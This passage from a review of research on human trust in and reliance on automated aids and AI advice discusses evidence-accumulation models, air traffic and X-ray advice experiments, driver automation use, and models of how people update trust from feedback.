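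They also tested whether people read the advice first and gave the recommended response a head start, but found no support for this in a model that allowed it. Thresholds hardly differed between trials with and without the aid. Boag and colleagues describe another experiment that did find a head start, in which people classified medical images after learning that a cue was right 65% of the time. The researchers used a diffusion model, which cannot separate inhibition from excitation because it keeps only one total of the evidence. So the way advice works may depend on the task, and the choice of model also limits what researchers can find.

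The protection was incomplete, because participants followed the aid's errors slightly too often for the payment scheme. They could earn up to A$5 in each block of 600 trials, and wrongly accepting the aid's advice cost nine times as much as wrongly rejecting it. Someone who followed the aid every time would have been right 540 times and wrong 60 times, for a score of 540 − 9 × 60 = 0. The aid raised overall accuracy from 89% to about 92%, but at the average accuracies in the table, a participant using it would have earned about A$3.10 a block, compared with about A$3.50 for someone who ignored it and was right 89% of the time. Participants knew that wrongly accepting advice would cost them more, but not how much more.

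The split between excitation and inhibition also depends on the baseline, which was trials without the aid. If people paid less attention to the aircraft when the aid was present, both accumulators would slow down, and the model would overestimate inhibition and underestimate excitation. For example, if advice raised one rate by 0.5 and lowered the other by 0.5, a general slowing of 0.4 would make these effects appear as +0.1 and −0.9. Responses in the first session did take longer with the aid (2.61 seconds) than without it (2.22 seconds), although people might have spent the extra time reading the advice.

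### Advice that guides and advice that triggers

Strickland and colleagues expected people to use excitation more when an aid was clearly better than they were. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) compared aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time on the same kind of task. The less reliable aid affected choices and response times less, and people trusted it less.

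People used the 75% aid mainly as an advisor, so the advice affected how they processed the aircraft but added little evidence of its own. With the 95% aid, they accumulated evidence directly from the advice. In the invented example, where a response needs 4 units of evidence, advice that adds 0.3 units a second would take about 13 seconds to trigger a response alone. Advice that adds 2 units a second would take 2 seconds, the same time as the correct response takes without advice. A person could then respond before looking properly at the aircraft.

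Simple trust updating would also predict that people follow a 95% aid more often, but it can't represent the change from advice guiding a decision to advice triggering one. This change matters for safety because two people might accept the same share of advice, one after checking each case and the other without checking, and only the first would be likely to catch an obvious error.

People who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice also reported more trust in the aid. Strickland and colleagues suggest that trust affects decisions by increasing this accumulation. Relying on the aid could also increase reported trust, if people judge their trust partly by how much they notice themselves relying on it. In the 2021 experiment, participants' trust ratings had no significant relation to how much the aid helped or harmed their performance, but all 24 had used an aid of the same reliability,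 so their trust may have varied little.

Workload may also matter. Researchers at MathPsych (2025), a mathematical psychology conference, presented a model of people who used an aid for one task while remembering to perform another without help. The aid produced both excitation and inhibition, and it made people faster and more accurate when they did only the aided task. People also lowered their thresholds for both tasks when they had the aid, which the researchers interpret as greater reliance. Evidence for the unaided task accumulated more slowly when the aid was present, so an aid for one task does not necessarily free attention for the other.

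### X-ray advice from algorithms and people

Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, compared advice that people believed came from an algorithm with advice they believed came from humans, whereas the air traffic studies compared advice with no advice. In two online experiments with 46 people each, participants looked at X-rays of limbs and pressed one of two keys to agree or disagree with the advice. In one block, the advice was labeled "AI". In the other, it was labeled "Other participants" in the first experiment and "Radiologists" in the second. The researchers controlled the advice in both blocks and made it right on about 65% of trials in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

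People took longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the first experiment, they accepted both equally often. In the second, they accepted AI advice less often only when it correctly stated that there was no fracture (88%, compared with 92% for radiologists' advice). Choices alone showed little sign of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good.

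Van Maanen and colleagues fitted eight versions of the racing-accumulator model, each allowing different parameters to vary with the advisor. They concluded that people set higher thresholds for AI advice but gathered evidence at the same rate. The table gives the estimated distance from the starting point to the threshold.

| Advice and response | Other participants | AI, first experiment | Radiologists | AI, second experiment |
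|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, agree | 3.51 | 3.90 | 4.18 | 4.37 |
| Right, disagree | 3.68 | 3.83 | 3.13 | 3.01 |
| Wrong, agree | 2.58 | 2.84 | 2.90 | 3.03 |
| Wrong, disagree | 4.43 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.43 |

The size of the effect is plausible. In the first experiment, evidence for agreeing with correct advice accumulated at 4.01 units a second, so the extra 0.39 units for AI advice would take about 97 milliseconds, close to the observed delay. In the second experiment, the extra 0.19 units would take about 41 milliseconds.

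The evidence that the threshold caused the delay is weaker than this match suggests, particularly in the second experiment. In the first, the probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice was 82 to 99% across the four rows. In the second, it was 70 to 83% in three rows and 31% in the other. The version that fitted the second experiment best also let the accumulation rate vary with the advisor, although the average rates were almost identical. Perhaps some people gathered evidence more slowly from AI advice and others more quickly.

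A larger problem is that the best-fitting versions let the threshold depend on whether the advice was right. Boag and colleagues treat thresholds as something people set before they see the display, because people cannot base a threshold on an answer they do not yet have. For the same reason, Strickland and colleagues did not let thresholds depend on whether the aircraft were in conflict. Yet in the X-ray model, the distance for agreeing with other participants is 3.51 when they are right and 2.58 when they are wrong, a difference more than twice the effect of the AI label.

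Van Maanen and colleagues interpret the shorter distance for agreeing as a general preference for agreement. Their figures for wrong advice fit this well. But when the radiologists' advice was right, the distance was shorter for disagreeing (3.13 compared with 4.18), so in the second experiment the mistaken response had the shorter distance whether the advice was right or wrong. The parameter may help the model fit hasty mistakes, which would be common in a task that kept prompting people to respond faster.

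The experiments also don't show how much people used the advice. In the second experiment, participants agreed with 84% of correct advice and 22% of wrong advice, so they judged about 82% of the images correctly, although the advice was correct on only 60% of trials. They could have done this by forming their own opinion of each X-ray and then checking whether the advice matched. A block of trials without advice would show whether the advice changed anyone's opinion. Van Maanen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were small and that they did not ask whether participants believed what they were told about the source of the advice.

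### Choosing whom to ask

In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) studied an earlier step, the choice of an adviser. They gave 102 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 imaginary situations in which a person needs guidance. Some called for facts and others for help with personal relationships. For each situation, the student moved a slider between an AI system, such as ChatGPT, and a human adviser.

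They fitted a diffusion model in which negative drift leads to the AI system and positive drift to the human.

| | Factual situations | Social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate | −1.26 | +0.70 |
| Distance between the two thresholds | 2.94 | 3.37 |
| Starting point (0 = AI, 1 = human) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the type of situation changed the drift rate and that students had almost no initial bias. The drift rate's change of sign is convincing evidence that students preferred AI for facts and people for social matters. The evidence on initial bias is less informative, because the model had a single starting point for all 30 situations. It could detect a general leaning towards AI or humans, but not one that differed between factual and social situations. The AI system was also always on the left of the screen, so a habit of moving the slider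 left would look like a preference for AI.

Their second main result is an average correlation of 0.74 between each student's slider positions and the drift rates for the 30 situations. They take this to mean that the drift rate reflects a person's confidence from moment to moment. But they estimated the drift rates from choices derived from those same slider positions, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable. They also used the same 30 drift rates for every student, so the correlation mainly shows that most students agreed about which situations suited AI.

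Response times in this task were difficult to interpret because students had to read a description and then position a slider, but the model used a single non-decision time of about 2.4 seconds for everyone and every situation. If one description took longer to read, the extra time would appear in the model as a higher threshold or a weaker drift. Boag and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, warn that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the task and the model's assumptions. The two-key air traffic task meets this condition much better. The students also never received any advice or found out whether an adviser would have been right, so the study measures a first preference rather than reliance developed through experience.

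### Attention within a decision, learning between decisions

These models bring back the timing of deliberation, which the 1993 theory included and EDFT left out, and they provide a measure of attention. When evidence accumulates more slowly but the display hasn't changed, Boag and colleagues infer that the person is giving the task less attention. In studies they review, drivers who were holding a conversation accumulated evidence for braking more slowly than undistracted drivers. But an average rate measures only how much attention a task receives, not how attention moves from one possible outcome to another, which the 1993 theory modeled.

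The method suits short decisions. Most of these models assume one continuous build-up of evidence, whereas a long decision may have several stages. Boag and colleagues report good fits for tasks with average response times of 2 to 10 seconds. They also report simulations that violated the single-stage assumption, in which the standard models still gave sensible results for decisions averaging up to 7.4 seconds. An operator who spends several minutes deciding whether to take over a pump is well outside that range.

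Models of advice usually lack learning from one trial to the next. In the 2021 air traffic model, the effect of advice was the same throughout the experiment, whether the aid had just failed or had been right twenty times in a row. Strickland and colleagues fit one version with separate values for each session, and inhibition was smaller in the second session. They called for models that include learning. Their task would suit such a model because participants found out after every trial whether their response was correct, and therefore whether the aid had been right.

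Researchers have already combined learning models with accumulation models for simpler tasks. A learning rule updates the value of each option after every trial, and these values set the accumulation rates or thresholds for the next decision. Boag and colleagues report that the combined models explain learning in laboratory tasks such as choosing between rewards and sorting items into categories, including data that standard accumulation models fail to fit. Strickland and colleagues have proposed using an accumulation model inside a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R, where it would produce each choice and its timing.

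A combined model of advice could use simple trust updating to set the strength of inhibition. In the earlier example, suppose inhibition equals trust, trust starts at 0.90 with a learning rate of 0.3, and the aid gives wrong advice three times in a row.

| Wrong advice | Trust beforehand | Rate for the correct response | Correct response reaches threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1.10 | 3.6 s |
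| Second | 0.63 | 1.37 | 2.9 s |
| Third | 0.44 | 1.56 | 2.6 s |

The wrong response would take 4 seconds, so this person rejects the advice all three times. The rejections become a second faster as trust falls, but an experimenter who recorded only the choices would see no learning in these trials.

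## Separating inertia from slow learning: studies of repeated use, 2022 to 2026

People can keep using automation at the same rate while changing how they use it. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, drivers used their cars' partial automation more than 70% of the time, and that share stayed about the same over six to eight weeks. But the system issued warnings increasingly often, probably because drivers were monitoring it less closely.

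When a machine changes but a person's trust ratings or use of it don't, the person may be learning slowly. They may have learned, but not enough to pass a switching threshold like the one in EDFT. They may think the other mode is better but not worth the effort of switching. Or their opinion may have changed without affecting the rating, because they round it or don't bother to move the slider. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer evidence would help a slow learner but not someone who finds the controls awkward.

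Suppose two people rate their trust in an aid at 80 out of 100, and its performance then drops to 40. One updates trust by a simple rule with a learning rate of 0.18 and reports every change. The other has a learning rate of 0.5 but changes the rating only when it is off by more than 35 points.

| Trial | Slow learner's rating | Fast learner's trust | Fast learner's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 60 | 80 |
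| 2 | 67 | 50 | 80 |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 80 |
| 4 | 58 | 43 | 43 |
| 5 | 55 | 41 | 43 |
| 6 | 52 | 41 | 43 |
| Average rating | 61 | | 61 |

An experimenter with only the average ratings would estimate the same learning rate for both people. Their trial-by-trial ratings look quite different, but averaging over a group hides this difference, because when each person's ratings jump once, but at different times, the group average is still a smooth curve.

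Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* found that people's average reliance on an aid's danger alarms rose gradually with use. In the study, 41 university students operated a simulated drone for 100 ten-second trials. They had to keep a drifting circle centred and search four photos for human figures, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" and was right on 80 of the trials. The students acted on 29% of danger alarms without checking the photos in the first quarter of the experiment, and on 54% in the last.

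Few individuals were near 54%. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 acted without checking on either more than 90% of alarms or fewer than 10%, in roughly equal numbers. With only seven or eight alarms in a quarter, "more than 90%" means all of them, so someone who usually followed nine alarms in ten would often be counted in the top group. But the standard deviation was 0.46, close to the 0.50 of a group split evenly between all and nothing. This does not establish that people had a threshold, because checking the photos took time from the other task, which gave anyone who thought the aid good enough a reason never to check.

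A switching cost looks much like a threshold in most records, but it should matter less when the person has more trials left to benefit from the switch. If switching loses 10 points and the other mode earns 2 points more per trial, switching gives a net gain with six trials left but not with four. EDFT's threshold would be the same in both cases. An experimenter could tell the two apart by varying how many trials remain and telling participants the number.

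### Drivers who seldom switched

In *The Impact of Automation Conditions on Reliance Dynamics and Decision-Making* (2022), researchers followed the use of automation from moment to moment. They reanalysed an experiment in which 16 people followed a lead car in a driving simulator, once by hand and four times with automation they could turn on and off. The automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and each kind had a more reliable and a less reliable version. The researchers defined reliance at time t as:

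R(t) = (time spent using automation so far)/t

This measure has its own inertia because it averages all use so far. Someone who uses the automation for the first five minutes and never again has a reliance of 1 at five minutes and still has 0.5 at ten. Reliance also keeps rising as long as current use is above the average so far, so it peaks after current use has begun to fall. The researchers found that reliance on the better and worse systems diverged after about 50 seconds, and took this as the time drivers needed to notice the difference, but drivers may have noticed sooner.

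Each driver started a run with 500 points and lost points for every error, from 2 for drifting out of lane to 100 for hitting a pedestrian. Two drivers scored below 300 on all five runs, and three scored above 400 on all five. In three of the four runs with automation, the low scorers switched less often and kept the automation on longer each time. The researchers concluded that low performers tend to stay with automation even when it is working badly.

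The figures for total use support this for only one of the two unreliable systems. When the automation controlled both speed and steering, the low scorers used it for 55% of the run and the high scorers for 19%. When it controlled speed alone, the low scorers used it for 22% and the high scorers for 65%. The low scorers therefore seem to have stayed in whichever mode they were in, including manual control. A high switching threshold would produce this pattern, but so would slow learning, or being too busy driving to think about the choice. Staying with poor automation may also have been sensible for these two drivers, since they scored below 300 when driving manually too.

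These results compare a group of two people with a group of three, so they are at most a reason to run a larger study. Bustamante Orellana and Kang (2023) analysed the same 16 drivers, so their work does not add a second sample. They estimated trust as a weighted sum of performance, risk and reliance, with the weights chosen to best predict use of the automation. They concluded that low performers had misjudged how far to trust it. But an estimate of trust that includes past use will predict later use whenever people seldom switch, so it cannot show whether trust or reliance is slow to change.

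### Ratings that stay still while behaviour changes

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured trust and behaviour separately. Their 80 participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

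Trust ratings, which participants gave every ten trials, did not change detectably in either group, but behaviour did. When the aid disagreed with their first answer, participants tended to adopt its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The trends were small, at two or three percentage points per block, and only the difference between them was statistically significant. Final answers also became more accurate as the aid improved, but this is weaker evidence of learning, because someone who accepted the same share of advice throughout would also have become more accurate.

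In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave 80 people feedback after every trial of a similar task, but trust did not follow the aid's reliability. Those who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout. A lack of feedback may therefore not be why people could not judge the aid in the earlier task.

Simple trust updating can't easily explain this. Even with a learning rate of 0.01, trust would have risen from 0.50 to about 0.86 in the group whose aid improved and fallen from 1.00 to about 0.64 in the group whose aid got worse, reversing which group trusted the aid more. Either first impressions had a lasting effect on trust, or the ratings did not reflect what people had come to expect of the aid. The 2025 experiment did not record people's answers before they received advice, so it cannot show how often they changed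 their minds.

Asking for trust ratings may also alter what the experimenter is trying to measure. In the dissertation *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance*, 118 people identified drones in images with automated aids. Giving trust ratings during the task made people rely on the aids more and rate their trust higher afterwards.

### Two-thirds of reported beliefs did not change

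In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) looked for unchanged ratings in a much larger dataset. They reanalysed their earlier experiment with 240 people, who did ten trials of each of three tasks. The simulated AI system was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the image trials. After every trial, participants saw the system's answer and the correct one, whether or not they had used it. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the system was to be right next time.

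The benchmark was a Bayesian learner, who combines a starting belief with the evidence so far:

belief = (S × p + c)/(S + c + f)

Here p is the belief at the start of the task, and c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers the AI system has given since. S is the number of past trials that the starting belief counts for. Where they could, Biswas and colleagues estimated S by asking participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. With a starting belief of 0.70 and an S of 10, one wrong answer should lower belief to 7/11, or 0.64.

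In the original analysis, Biswas and colleagues found that people's ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark, and described this as a general tendency to underreact to evidence. In the reanalysis, the slope of rating changes against benchmark changes was 0.494, so when the benchmark fell by 6 points, ratings fell by about 3 on average. But the rating did not change on 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, and among the ratings that did change, the slope was 0.949.

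People were more likely to change a rating when the AI system's result was further from what they had expected, as they would if they had a threshold for changing ratings or rounded their answers. If a random third of the ratings had changed, with a slope of 0.949, the overall slope would have been only about 0.31.

Selecting the reports that moved also selects the trials on which belief changed most, so the 0.949 does not mean that people learn almost ideally whenever they learn at all. Suppose the benchmark calls for a drop of 10 points on each of five trials, and a person's belief drops by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points, which averages half the benchmark. If the person moves the slider only for drops of 7 or more, the two reports that move average 8 points, and the person looks like a much better learner. For this reason, Biswas and colleagues do not treat 0.949 as a learning rate.

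People may also report the same rating after their belief has changed. The next table shows what a person would report under some of the reporting rules that Biswas and colleagues considered. The person's last rating was 60, and their belief then falls to 54 and later to 49.

| How the person reports | Rating when belief is 54 | Rating when belief is 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 54 | 49 |
| Only if the rating is at least 10 points out | 60 | 49 |
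| To the nearest 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Halfway between the last rating and the belief | 57 | 53 |
| Never changes the rating | 60 | 60 |

After the first drop, three of these people give the same rating. More ratings would distinguish them, but each participant gave only ten per task.

Biswas and colleagues fitted models of this kind to 656 series of ten ratings. A model with no change at all fitted best in 35.5% of the series, and simple updating with different learning rates for good and bad news fitted best in 26.1%. The threshold model fitted best in 5.0%, and simple updating with one rate in 4.3%. These shares do not reliably show how common each process is. In tests on simulated data, the method identified the correct model 48% of the time when the data came from the threshold model, but only 4% of the time when they came from the rounding model. The scoring also favours the no-change model,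 which has no parameters to fit.

People who never changed a rating in 30 trials began with ratings about as far from the AI system's true accuracy as other people's, but by the end their ratings were off by 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 for the others. Being right from the start therefore does not explain why they never changed their ratings. The tendency also depended partly on the person. When the no-change model fitted best in two of a person's tasks, it also fitted best in the third 82% of the time, compared with 11% when it fitted best in neither of the other two. Either a lasting habit of leaving the slider alone or a lasting reluctance to learn would produce this pattern.

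Fatigue may have contributed too, since participants gave four ratings after every trial, or 120 in all. They changed their ratings of the AI system on about 37% of the first three trials of a task and on 29 to 33% of later trials. However, a Bayesian learner also makes smaller changes as evidence accumulates, so more of those changes would fall below a threshold.

Ratings changed about as often when people had delegated to the AI system (30% of trials) as when they had not (33%). EDFT predicts a similar rate of learning in both cases because participants could always see how the system had performed.

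In the original analysis that included both belief and self-confidence, self-confidence had about four-fifths as much effect on delegation as belief, in the opposite direction, although Biswas and colleagues describe belief as the dominant influence. That analysis left out the person's previous choice, so it did not test for inertia of reliance. The same data could also help with the reporting problem, because if people delegated less after a failure that left their rating unchanged, their belief had probably changed.

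### Simple updating in a simple task

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, explained learning without a threshold or memory for past episodes. Their 200 participants watched moving dots, saw which colour an AI system had judged more numerous and how confident it was, then guessed whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. Depending on the group, this confidence was a fair guide, too high, too low, or reversed (high confidence usually meant a wrong answer). Participants received feedback on each of 50 trials.

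The model uses log odds, L(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)], to turn the AI system's confidence, c, into the person's estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

L(v) = b + w × L(c)

The person's baseline trust is b, and w is their sensitivity to the AI system's confidence. After feedback g, which is 1 if the AI system was right and 0 if it was wrong, both change in proportion to the error in the estimate:

b(new) = b + α(g − v)

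w(new) = w + β(g − v)L(c)

The learning rates α and β each have one value for right answers and another for wrong ones. With the average starting values, 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, a person expects an answer given with 90% confidence to be right 89% of the time. If that answer is wrong, then with the rates fitted to the group that saw overconfident advice, the estimate for the next answer at 90% confidence falls to 82%. For an answer at 50% confidence, it falls from 65% to 55%. The model still uses the error that drives simple trust updating, but one failure now changes both b and w.

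People's accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials to 86–88% in the last ten, except in the group with reversed confidence, where it rose from 42% to 69%. The model matched 75% of people's judgements and reproduced the improvement. Li and Steyvers compare the 75% with the 50% expected by chance, which is a low standard. The best fixed cut-off on the confidence scale would have been right about 97% of the time, so in the last ten trials of the three easier conditions it would have matched at least 83% of people's judgements without any learning. The overall match is therefore a weak test of the model, although a fixed cut-off could not explain the improvement. Li and Steyvers also estimated six parameters for each person from the same 50 judgements and did not fit a rival model with a threshold or episodic memory.

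In the reversed group, 44% of participants still did not exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials. In the model, their learning rates for sensitivity are much lower than those of the other participants. Li and Steyvers had sorted people by how well they did late in the task, so a difference in fitted learning rates was almost inevitable. The low performers had also learned something. Their sensitivity started positive and ended near zero, so they had stopped taking high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one. A person who tried out one rule at a time might behave the same way.

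### Where simple updating runs out

Li and Steyvers' participants could not do the task by hand. Biswas and colleagues' participants could act alone, but in both studies people had to decide afresh on every trial, so they had no current mode to stay in. Models need a threshold or a switching cost mainly for tasks like driving, where the last choice stays in force until the person changes it.

Both experiments also showed people how the AI system had done on every trial, so neither tested what happens to trust while performance is hidden.

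A model that stores memories of different situations becomes useful when one machine does several jobs. In the original analysis by Biswas and colleagues, people whose belief in the AI system was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. A model with a single running value of trust would predict that all 10 points carry over, and a model with a separate value for each task would predict that none do. An instance-based model, which Biswas and colleagues did not fit to these data, could predict a result in between because memories from a different task would count for less.

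An experiment to separate the causes of an unchanging record would need an aid that gets worse and later recovers, and a mode that stays set until the person changes it. The experimenter could make switching slower for some people than for others. If slow controls delayed the switch without changing the ratings, the time needed to switch would explain the delay. Paying half the participants for accurate ratings would help show how many unchanged ratings came from careless reporting.
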